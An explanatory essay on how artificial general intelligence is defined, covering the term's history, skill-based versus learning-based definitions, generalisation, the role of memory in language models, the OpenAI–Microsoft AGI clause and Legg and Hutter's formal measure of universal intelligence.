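# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the role of generalisation and memory in them

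## What the term means and why memory enters into it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine with roughly the intellectual breadth of a person. The term distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a spam filter, which does only one sort of task. People usually describe AGI as a machine that can learn or perform any intellectual task a human can. Researchers disagree about whether a machine must already be able to do work such as accounting to qualify, or only be able to learn it. Learning requires memory because a machine can use what it learned earlier only if it has retained it.

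### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He feared that weapons factories able to run without people would destabilise any standoff between equal powers. He defined AGI as systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. These systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. His definition already includes both acquiring knowledge and doing human work. Gubrud also pointed out that such a machine and its software could be copied without a 20-year education, in numbers limited only by manufacturing capacity.

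The people who spread the term came up with it independently of Gubrud. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and the book was published in the mid-2000s as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper some years later.

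The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected to it partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is a poor description of a program like Deep Blue, which played chess well. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" was also attractive because it recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel concedes that the word is an overstatement, since no real system will ever be totally general.

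Researchers adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" partly in protest at the direction AI research had taken. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, Pei Wang (2007) recalls that AI research began with the goal of building a thinking machine. After several ambitious projects failed, mainstream researchers gradually turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Wang writes that many in the new field saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the label. Researchers in the field held a workshop for about 40 people in 2006 and have run a conference since 2008. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", rather than one able to solve every kind of problem.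 The condition "given proper experience" makes learning central to their definition.

AGI has since come to mean something well above human level to many people, according to Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In the article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objects that breadth and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models. He uses "general" to mean that one can ask the system for almost anything, which leaves open how well it copes with work it has never done.

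### Having a skill and acquiring one

Suppose an online shop hires two people for its returns desk. One has spent five years in the same job at a competitor, using the same software, and is competent on her first day. The other has never done anything like it. He makes many mistakes in his first week and is competent after a month.

The experienced hire scores far higher on a test given the first morning. The shop learns almost nothing from it about how the two will do when the software changes, or when the desk closes and both have to move to purchasing. She may also be the faster learner, but a first-day test cannot show that. A performance definition of AGI is like this test because it depends on which tasks the system can do now. A learning definition depends on how well the system acquires skills that its makers did not build or train into it.

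The best-known argument for distinguishing skill from learning ability is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet accepts that in people, skill is usually evidence of learning ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for machines, because their developers can get them to nearly any level of skill at a chosen task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score then reflects the developers' intelligence and the size of their data set, and the machine itself may have almost no ability to learn.

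Chollet finds the split among the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky defined the field in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy cared more about tasks that were new to a machine and that nobody had prepared it for. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with something new.

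Performance can still be the right thing to measure. Chollet says that a test of skill is perfectly adequate when the task as specified is all one wants done. If the shop's rules never change, it has no reason to prefer the better learner. Intelligence may also involve more than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a sprawling notion can be reduced to it.

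The novice is better on the twentieth day of his month because he retains what he learned on the first nineteen. If he lost each day's experience overnight, he would start every day as a beginner, however quickly he learned during it.

### Degrees of generalisation

Generalisation means doing well in situations that differ from those in which one learned. Chollet's paper has a scale for how much they differ.

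The lowest level of the scale is no generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position is at this level, since no position can be new to it. *Local generalisation* is the ability to handle new examples of a known task. An image classifier trained on many labelled cats and dogs, for instance, can sort a photograph it has never seen. *Broad generalisation* is the ability to handle a whole domain, including situations the designers did not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. *Extreme generalisation* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before.

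The novice at the shop needs local generalisation to handle the five-hundredth complaint about a broken lamp. He needs broad generalisation to spend a week covering for colleagues across customer service, dealing with whatever comes up. He would need extreme generalisation if the shop sent him abroad to negotiate with a lamp factory.

Whether a system has generalised also depends on whose experience counts. A chatbot may handle a complaint absent from its training data because a developer foresaw it and wrote a rule. Chollet therefore distinguishes generalisation to situations new to the system from a stricter, "developer-aware" kind, in which the situation is new to both the system and its developer. The stricter kind is hard to test, since the developers of a modern language model may not know everything in its training text.

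In 2019 Chollet judged that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation, and that only living things showed the extreme kind. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports more recent results for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the benchmark in Chollet's paper that puts the player into unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions in words. Each run used a harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it keeps between steps. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against reading such scores as proof of AGI. But the model was the same in both runs, and the Society describes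 the difference between them as how much of the model's earlier reasoning carried over.

### One message, two right answers

A customer writes to the returns desk: "The lamp arrived broken. Please send another one." The right response is to send another lamp. Now suppose that on Monday the manager told the staff that this model can catch fire. When an identical message arrives on Tuesday, the right response is a refund and a warning to unplug the lamp.

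The *context* is the situation that determines which learned response is right. Sometimes it is visible, as when a French driver comes off the ferry at Dover and sees the traffic keeping left. On the returns desk, Tuesday's message contains no sign of the change, so the employee has to remember it and recognise that what he heard on Monday applies to the message. *Contextual inference* means using present cues and remembered experience to work out which context one is in, or that the context is a new one.

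Practice on ordinary complaints does not help here, because the message looks exactly like five hundred earlier ones. An employee who goes by the wording alone will confidently send the lamp. This is the basis for the argument that generalisation depends on identifying the context, which in turn depends on memory.

### Memory in people and in language models

Psychologists divide human memory into several kinds, and four of them recur in writing about AI. Working memory holds the small amount of information a person has in mind at the moment. Episodic memory holds particular events, with their time and circumstances. Semantic memory holds general facts, separate from the occasion on which a person learned them. Procedural memory holds skills that a person can use without thinking through each step.

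A language model can hold information in three places. The *weights* are the numbers, set in training, that hold what the model has learned. The *context window* is the text and other input that the model can process at once. *External memory* consists of notes, files or a database outside the model. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares human and AI memory, gives a similar list. The table lists the kinds of human memory alongside these places, using the returns desk as the example.

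| Kind of human memory | On the returns desk | Nearest place in a language model | Does it change during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The complaint on the screen and the half-formed reply | Context window | Yes, with every input |
| Episodic | The manager's warning on Monday | Context window during the session; external memory afterwards, if the harness provides one | Yes |
| Semantic | The rule on who gets a replacement | Weights, for facts from training; external memory, for later ones | Weights: no, in most released systems. External memory: yes |
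| Procedural | Issuing a refund without thinking about the steps | Weights; external memory, for written scripts | Weights: no, in most released systems. External memory: yes |

People and models differ in the entries for the weights. A person's facts and skills keep changing with use, whereas most developers fix a model's weights before release because, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, constant updating is costly and complicated. If θ stands for the weights and *x* for everything in the context window, the model's response *y* follows a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, θ). If θ never changes, two identical inputs get the same distribution of responses, whatever happened in between, so all adaptation has to come through *x*.

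For the lamp, this means that Monday's warning can affect Tuesday's reply only if it is in the context window on Tuesday. It may still be there because nobody closed the session, or someone may type it in again. Otherwise the harness must have saved a note and must fetch it at the right moment. External memory still depends on the context window because, as *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, retrieved documents have to go into the model's input before the model can use them. So something must first recognise that the note is relevant, which itself requires contextual inference. A search that matches wording might find a hundred notes about broken lamps and miss the one about fires.

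Weights are usually fixed, but they do not have to be. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys architectures in which the model itself stores and updates information as it runs, including some with parameters that the model can rewrite.

A model whose weights stay fixed can also do much of the novice's learning through external memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026), by researchers at The Memory Company, a firm with an interest in the result, tested agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) with and without a store of plain-language rules distilled from past episodes. The feedback was either a verdict of success or failure, or a correction afterwards. Both groups started at the same level. Over repeated trials, the agents without the store stayed at that level, while those with it improved as the store filled. This happened with both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5,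 and neither model's weights changed. Definitions of AGI can differ on whether such a system has learned the job or only stores useful notes on it.

According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), retrieval from notes gets worse as they pile up, because stale documents crowd out current ones and poor entries accumulate, so a memory system also needs a way to forget. The survey also does not expect longer context windows to be enough on their own for long tasks.

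Papers disagree about how seriously to take the human labels. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the standard psychological model of working memory "maps neatly" onto a language model and its context window. It describes an agent that processes hundreds of requests and condenses them into a general rule, and it treats deciding when to do this as the hard part. *Learning to Remember* (2026) is more cautious. It calls retrieved episodes engineered records, unlike human recollections, and warns against mistaking a long context window for durable memory. The more cautious view seems right. The labels are useful for asking what a system can retain, but they are not evidence that it retains things the way people do.

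In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describes AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, and expects it within two to three years. Huang could be right if AGI only has to match the experienced hire, skilled on the first day and no better after a month, but his claim may be premature if AGI also needs the novice's ability to improve on the job. The questions are therefore whether memory belongs in the definition of AGI and how much the answer changes the date of its arrival.

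## The competing definitions and what each requires

Most definitions of AGI are one sentence long, and people who disagree about whether it has arrived are often using different definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions along two axes. The first is whether a definition is based on performance or learning. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper leaves consciousness aside because nobody has a test for it that a system could fail. Definitions that agree on both axes can still differ on smaller points, such as whether the system has to be affordable, and in many cases these points determine whether a system qualifies as AGI.

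### Doing the work now

In Demis Hassabis's version of the everyday definition, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, AGI is a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". It is unclear which humans he means. Some people can translate Finnish poetry and some can prove theorems in topology, but hardly anyone can do both, so a machine that could do every task that at least one human can do would be far beyond any individual. If the definition covers only what an ordinary adult can do, the requirement is much lower.

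The word "cognitive" also excludes physical work such as plumbing, which some people would include. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, for example, proposed making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test.

OpenAI takes its tasks from the labour market instead. Its Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs an expert on hand, and "outperform" excludes a system that only matches humans. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson similarly wrote in 2005 that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for.

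The word "most" in the Charter definition is ambiguous because work can be measured by wages or by number of workers. Suppose that 40 of every 100 workers do office work, the rest do physical work, and the office workers earn 60% of all wages. A machine that outperformed every office worker but could not do physical work would do most of the work as measured by wages, but less than half as measured by workers. The definition does not exclude physical work, so whether this machine was AGI would depend on the measure.

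The Charter definition also doesn't include a condition on cost. If a clerk handles a complaint for £2 and a machine handles it better for £40, the machine outperforms the clerk, though no shop would buy it. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that nobody could finish testing for this kind of AGI because the list of tasks keeps growing.

### Learning the work

Goertzel and Pennachin, who edited the book that spread the term, defined AGI as systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their ...". The systems must also have some self-understanding and self-control. The definition doesn't list tasks or compare systems with people, so a system that learned more slowly than any human could qualify.

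The phrase "at the time of their creation" means that the learning happens after the makers have finished their work, so a language model with fixed weights would need external memory to keep what it learned beyond a single session.

Some researchers would also limit how much experience a system may learn from. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. He expects one that has read far less than people have and still learns and reasons much better. By that standard, a model could have every skill on the Charter's list and still fail because it needed too much experience to learn them.

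*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) uses another kind of learning definition. Open Philanthropy, a funder, was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI, and one of its two questions was how likely AGI was by January 2043. A footnote describes AGI as, roughly, AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do almost every task of economic or strategic value for about what a human costs, or less. This definition sets one cost condition for the training and another for the work, and the £40 complaint handler would not meet it.

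Open Philanthropy's definition uses the verb "be trained", so the developers can do the teaching, and the system never has to learn anything by itself once it is in use. If a returns desk got new refund rules on a Friday, Goertzel and Pennachin's machine would have to learn them on the job, whereas developers could retrain Open Philanthropy's over the weekend. For an economist, the two machines may be worth much the same if rules do not change too often, but only Goertzel and Pennachin's needs a memory of its own.

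Schukraft and Favaloro called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept" and attached little importance to their own wording. They said they were interested in the potential existential threat from advanced AI, so they also welcomed essays about related ideas such as human-level AI.

### Grades instead of a line

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), whose authors were mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid of breadth and performance. On breadth, a system is either narrow or general, and a general one covers a wide range of non-physical tasks. On performance, an "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those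 who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English.

Chess engines fit easily in the grid as superhuman but narrow systems. Morris and colleagues placed the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the lowest level for general systems, "emerging AGI". They also held that a system can reach a level without being deployed, because deployment depends on laws and public acceptance as well as ability.

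"Levels of AGI" counts the ability to learn new skills as a metacognitive task, meaning one that involves managing one's own thinking, and treats such abilities as prerequisites for generality. Its scheme therefore requires both skill, which it measures in percentiles, and the ability to learn. A system that could not learn would not be general, however high its scores. The paper sets no condition on how long a system must keep what it learns.

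Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate the criteria further, grading an agent's generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity on four scales. The generality scale has five grades, with single-task systems at the bottom. OpenAI's Charter combines autonomy, performance and breadth in one sentence. Separate scales let people describe a system as very broad but in need of constant supervision, without deciding whether to call it AGI.

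The table compares the definitions that set a threshold. None of them makes memory an explicit condition, though most require it indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), by contrast, score long-term memory directly.

| Definition | Whose task list | Human comparison | Skill or learning | Physical tasks | Cost | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Whatever humans can do | "Humans", unspecified | Skill | Left out | No condition | Needed for long tasks |
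| OpenAI Charter | The labour market | Better than "humans", unspecified | Skill | Not excluded | No condition | Needed for long jobs |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | No fixed list | None | Both | Not specified | No condition | Needed for learning after creation |
| Schukraft and Favaloro | The economy and strategy | Human cost | Learning, through training | Not excluded | Affordable training; work at human cost or less | Weights may be enough |
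| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of cognitive tasks | From an unskilled person, through the median and higher percentiles of skilled adults, to all humans | Both | Left out | No condition | Needed for learning new skills |

### An expert that forgets overnight

A hypothetical system is an expert at every office task. It drafts contracts, reconciles accounts and answers complaints better than 95% of the professionals who do that work. During the day it learns as well as a good trainee. It sends its finished work to customers but keeps no notes, and every morning it returns to the state in which its makers released it.

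The system does well by the Charter definition when jobs are short. It can finish most complaints and invoices in a day, and it does them better than people. Whether this adds up to most economically valuable work depends on how one counts physical jobs. In a three-week audit, somebody would have to brief the system every morning on what it had found so far, so it would hardly be "highly autonomous".

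Hassabis's wording should exclude it, because people can follow an audit for three weeks or learn a language over a year, and both are cognitive tasks. But most exams use only tasks that fit into an afternoon, so they would never reveal the fault.

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition is harder to apply because its wording leaves room for argument. If someone teaches a system a new accounting rule on Monday, it may use the rule perfectly that day but have no memory of it on Tuesday. On Monday, the system learned to solve a problem that it did not know about at its creation. But nobody would ordinarily say that a trainee had learned a rule if he forgot it every night, so it seems fairer to fail the system.

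The forgetting matters much less under Open Philanthropy's definition, because the system's makers can train the new rule into its weights, which persist overnight. If they can do this quickly and cheaply for nearly all valuable tasks, the system meets the definition, even though it will never remember a customer.

A system could perform at expert level on any task that fits into a day but not retain the skills it learns. Its place on Morris and colleagues' grid depends on whether learning a skill includes keeping it. If it does, the system lacks one of the prerequisites for generality and is a very large collection of narrow skills. If learning a skill temporarily is enough, the system is an expert AGI.

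Giving the system a notebook would remove many of these failures, provided that it could find the right notes. Its makers might then claim that it had become AGI, even though the model inside it had not changed. That claim is reasonable under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, because they defined AI *systems*, and a notebook can be part of a system.

### Are people general?

Several of these definitions measure generality by comparison with people. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake because human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people very good at what they needed to survive, such as moving about and understanding what they see. People find these tasks easy and chess hard, but the reverse is true for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

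Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. He is much better than other people, but programmers can fairly easily build a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that we fail to notice only because we compare people with each other. Humans also cannot use echolocation at a high level, as some animals do.

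Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans can adapt to only a limited range of tasks. People adapt well to the sorts of task that mattered in their evolution but cannot reach a high level at many others, and they do not notice these limits because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore reject the obvious argument that humans are general because they can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or mathematics, though they agree that adapting is what matters.

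Hassabis replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with him. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. With enough time, memory and data, a brain could likewise learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, whereas Hassabis seems to mean adapting to any computable task given unlimited resources. They think people can do neither. People have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

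This is a good answer to Hassabis's claim about the brain, since nobody has unlimited memory. It is a weaker argument against the definitions, because "about as broad as a person" is a usable standard whether or not "general" is the right name for it, and Goertzel had already conceded that the word is an overstatement. Goldfeder and colleagues foresee this objection and reply that the choice of word matters when it names the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe that people are general will try to copy people, and may overlook useful things that people cannot do.

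They also argue that generality is a poor use of resources. They start from David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no single learning method is best for every problem. If a developer spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes because its makers designed it for that. In their view, an AI that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist.

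The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern a learner could use. Human tasks have a lot in common, since most involve language, physical objects or other people. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. The argument therefore works against a machine that can do anything, but much less well against one with human breadth.

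Their proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which they believe is easier to measure than an endless list of abilities. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but without his comparison to people.

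But a tester still has to choose tasks on which to measure the speed. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define which tasks are useful, so the tester must again decide whose list to use. The expert that forgets overnight would also score very well on speed unless the tester retested it the next morning.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

Another complaint is that AI's abilities are too uneven for the term "AGI" to be useful. In an exchange posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Milan points out that AI is already superhuman at many things and far worse than people at many others. People now routinely say that AGI is badly specified and then discuss when it will arrive.

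Andrew Conner, the other participant in the exchange, compares AGI to an "artificial general machine" that someone might have imagined in the 19th century. Machines became incomparably better than people at digging holes and bending metal. They are about as good as people at washing dishes, and people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook humans at mechanical tasks, and he expects the same to be true of intelligence.

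The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in June 2026 that a concept can have a vague boundary without being empty, and compared AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The Bay Area has no exact boundary that everyone agrees on, but a driver leaving Los Angeles can still say she is going there and estimate when she will arrive. Once she is in Oakland, she has clearly arrived, so the vagueness matters only for a few miles of the drive. Conner similarly thinks it is meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, and worth planning for, even if nobody notices the day it becomes true.

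Irving's comparison with the Bay Area is a good reply to people who say that a term without a sharp boundary means nothing. It helps less when a term has several meanings. Everyone agrees on roughly where the Bay Area is, but the expert that forgets overnight is clearly AGI under one definition and clearly not under another, and would be even if both definitions had sharp boundaries. Writers can avoid this ambiguity by saying whose definition they are using.

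A vague boundary also causes trouble when somebody has to act at the moment of crossing it. For example, a haulage firm whose contract pays a bonus on entering the Bay Area needs to know exactly where the area begins, although an ordinary driver does not.

### Who benefits from the term

In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025), two critics of the AI industry, argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people who claim to be building it. They call the term a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow lead to endless abundance. One of their examples is Mark Zuckerberg, who said he had no pithy one-sentence definition.

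Hanna and Bender believe that taking AGI seriously has practical effects. It makes a program that is good at predicting words look like a solution to homelessness or climate change. Promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a large American investment in AI infrastructure, and the US House of Representatives' passage of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears such promises to ask what social or political problem the speaker wants to paper over.

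A word can refer to something real even when people have a stake in its definition, as insurers do with "flood". The researchers who first took up AGI also had little to gain from it. Goertzel told Musser that in the lean years of the 1990s, people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was a nutcase. But Hanna and Bender are right that money has shaped the definitions, and the clearest case is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

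### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, their contract defined AGI with the Charter's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The deal excluded AGI itself, but OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

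VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* reported OpenAI's position that the six members of its non-profit board would make that decision. Under the contract, Microsoft's licences would not cover a system once the board had decided it was AGI. OpenAI would therefore judge when Microsoft's rights ran out, using a definition that depends on the meaning of the word "most".

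The companies later added a profit threshold. Willison recounts a December 2024 report in The Information that, under an undisclosed agreement from the year before, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the condition about valuable work. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

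Profit is easier to check than performance across most of the world's work, but it is poor evidence of generality. A narrow system that is extremely good at placing advertisements might pass a profit test, while a system as capable as any person might fail it because competitors sold something equally good for less.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last only until AGI. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end its access to them.

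OpenAI and Microsoft did not define AGI in the announcement. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Two months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* sets that remark beside a later exchange in which Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came.

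In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether they had reached it were unchanged. Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a cap. Microsoft's licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

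OpenAI did not mention AGI in that announcement. Willison took its wording about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

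## Formal measures of general intelligence

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the sum of a system's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. "On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) instead divides what a system learned to do by the information it needed to learn it. Neither formula has a threshold for AGI, so both can rank systems but cannot determine whether a system is AGI.

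### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the first formula for general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed ten definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The formal measure treats every task as a repeated exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. If the agent handles customer returns, for example, the observation might be a complaint, the action a reply and the reward the customer's rating. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it isn't told in advance what earns reward, so it has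 to find out by acting.

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, also given everything so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
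- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, in an IQ test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a polynomial with five terms fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

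Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the first and fails completely in the other two, while a learner does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

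The learner has the higher total score, even though it does worse than the specialist at the specialist's own task. The specialist would have scored even lower, only 0.125, if it had been perfect only in the third environment. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue. Chess has a small weight because its rules need a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a very basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

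### Memory without limit or cost

The agent in the formula chooses each action based on its whole history, which grows with every cycle. The formula does not limit how much of that history the agent can store, or lower the agent's score for storing and searching it.

Legg and Hutter use a small example to show why memory raises the score. An environment offers two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic program cannot exploit this pattern because its observation is always the same and it keeps no record of its previous action, but a version that records the last two steps can. They conclude that agents with longer histories are in general more intelligent. This conclusion is slightly hasty, since a larger table of records also takes longer to fill, which reduces reward wherever the extra history is irrelevant.

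The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run exactly. Before each action, AIXI weights every environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits AIXI's entire history, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

Many other definitions of intelligence refer to limited resources, and Legg and Hutter call this reference "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if real machines always have limits, those limits will already show in their performance. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. A rat with human abilities would also not be more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

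The rat is a good argument against rewarding small size. But a machine with finite storage has to choose what to keep and how to find it again, which an agent with free access to its whole history never has to do.

Two proposals from October 2026 take a system's limited resources into account. *From Grind to Grasp* fixes the information that a system may receive, varies the amount of work it may do, and calls the resulting profile of performance the system's "grasp". On this measure, a system that had to search a year of records to answer each complaint would do badly when it had little time. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that helps a system predict and control its surroundings, so storing a lot of structure is not enough. The paper concedes that researchers still need a good way to measure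 which structure is useful.

### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs, just as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Because K is in the exponent, a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

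Such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on another machine the three environments in the table need programs of one, five and six bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/32 and 1/64. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the learner drops to about 0.44, and the specialist now ranks as more intelligent.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how extreme the problem can be. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. When they give this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine makes it almost the most intelligent policy possible.

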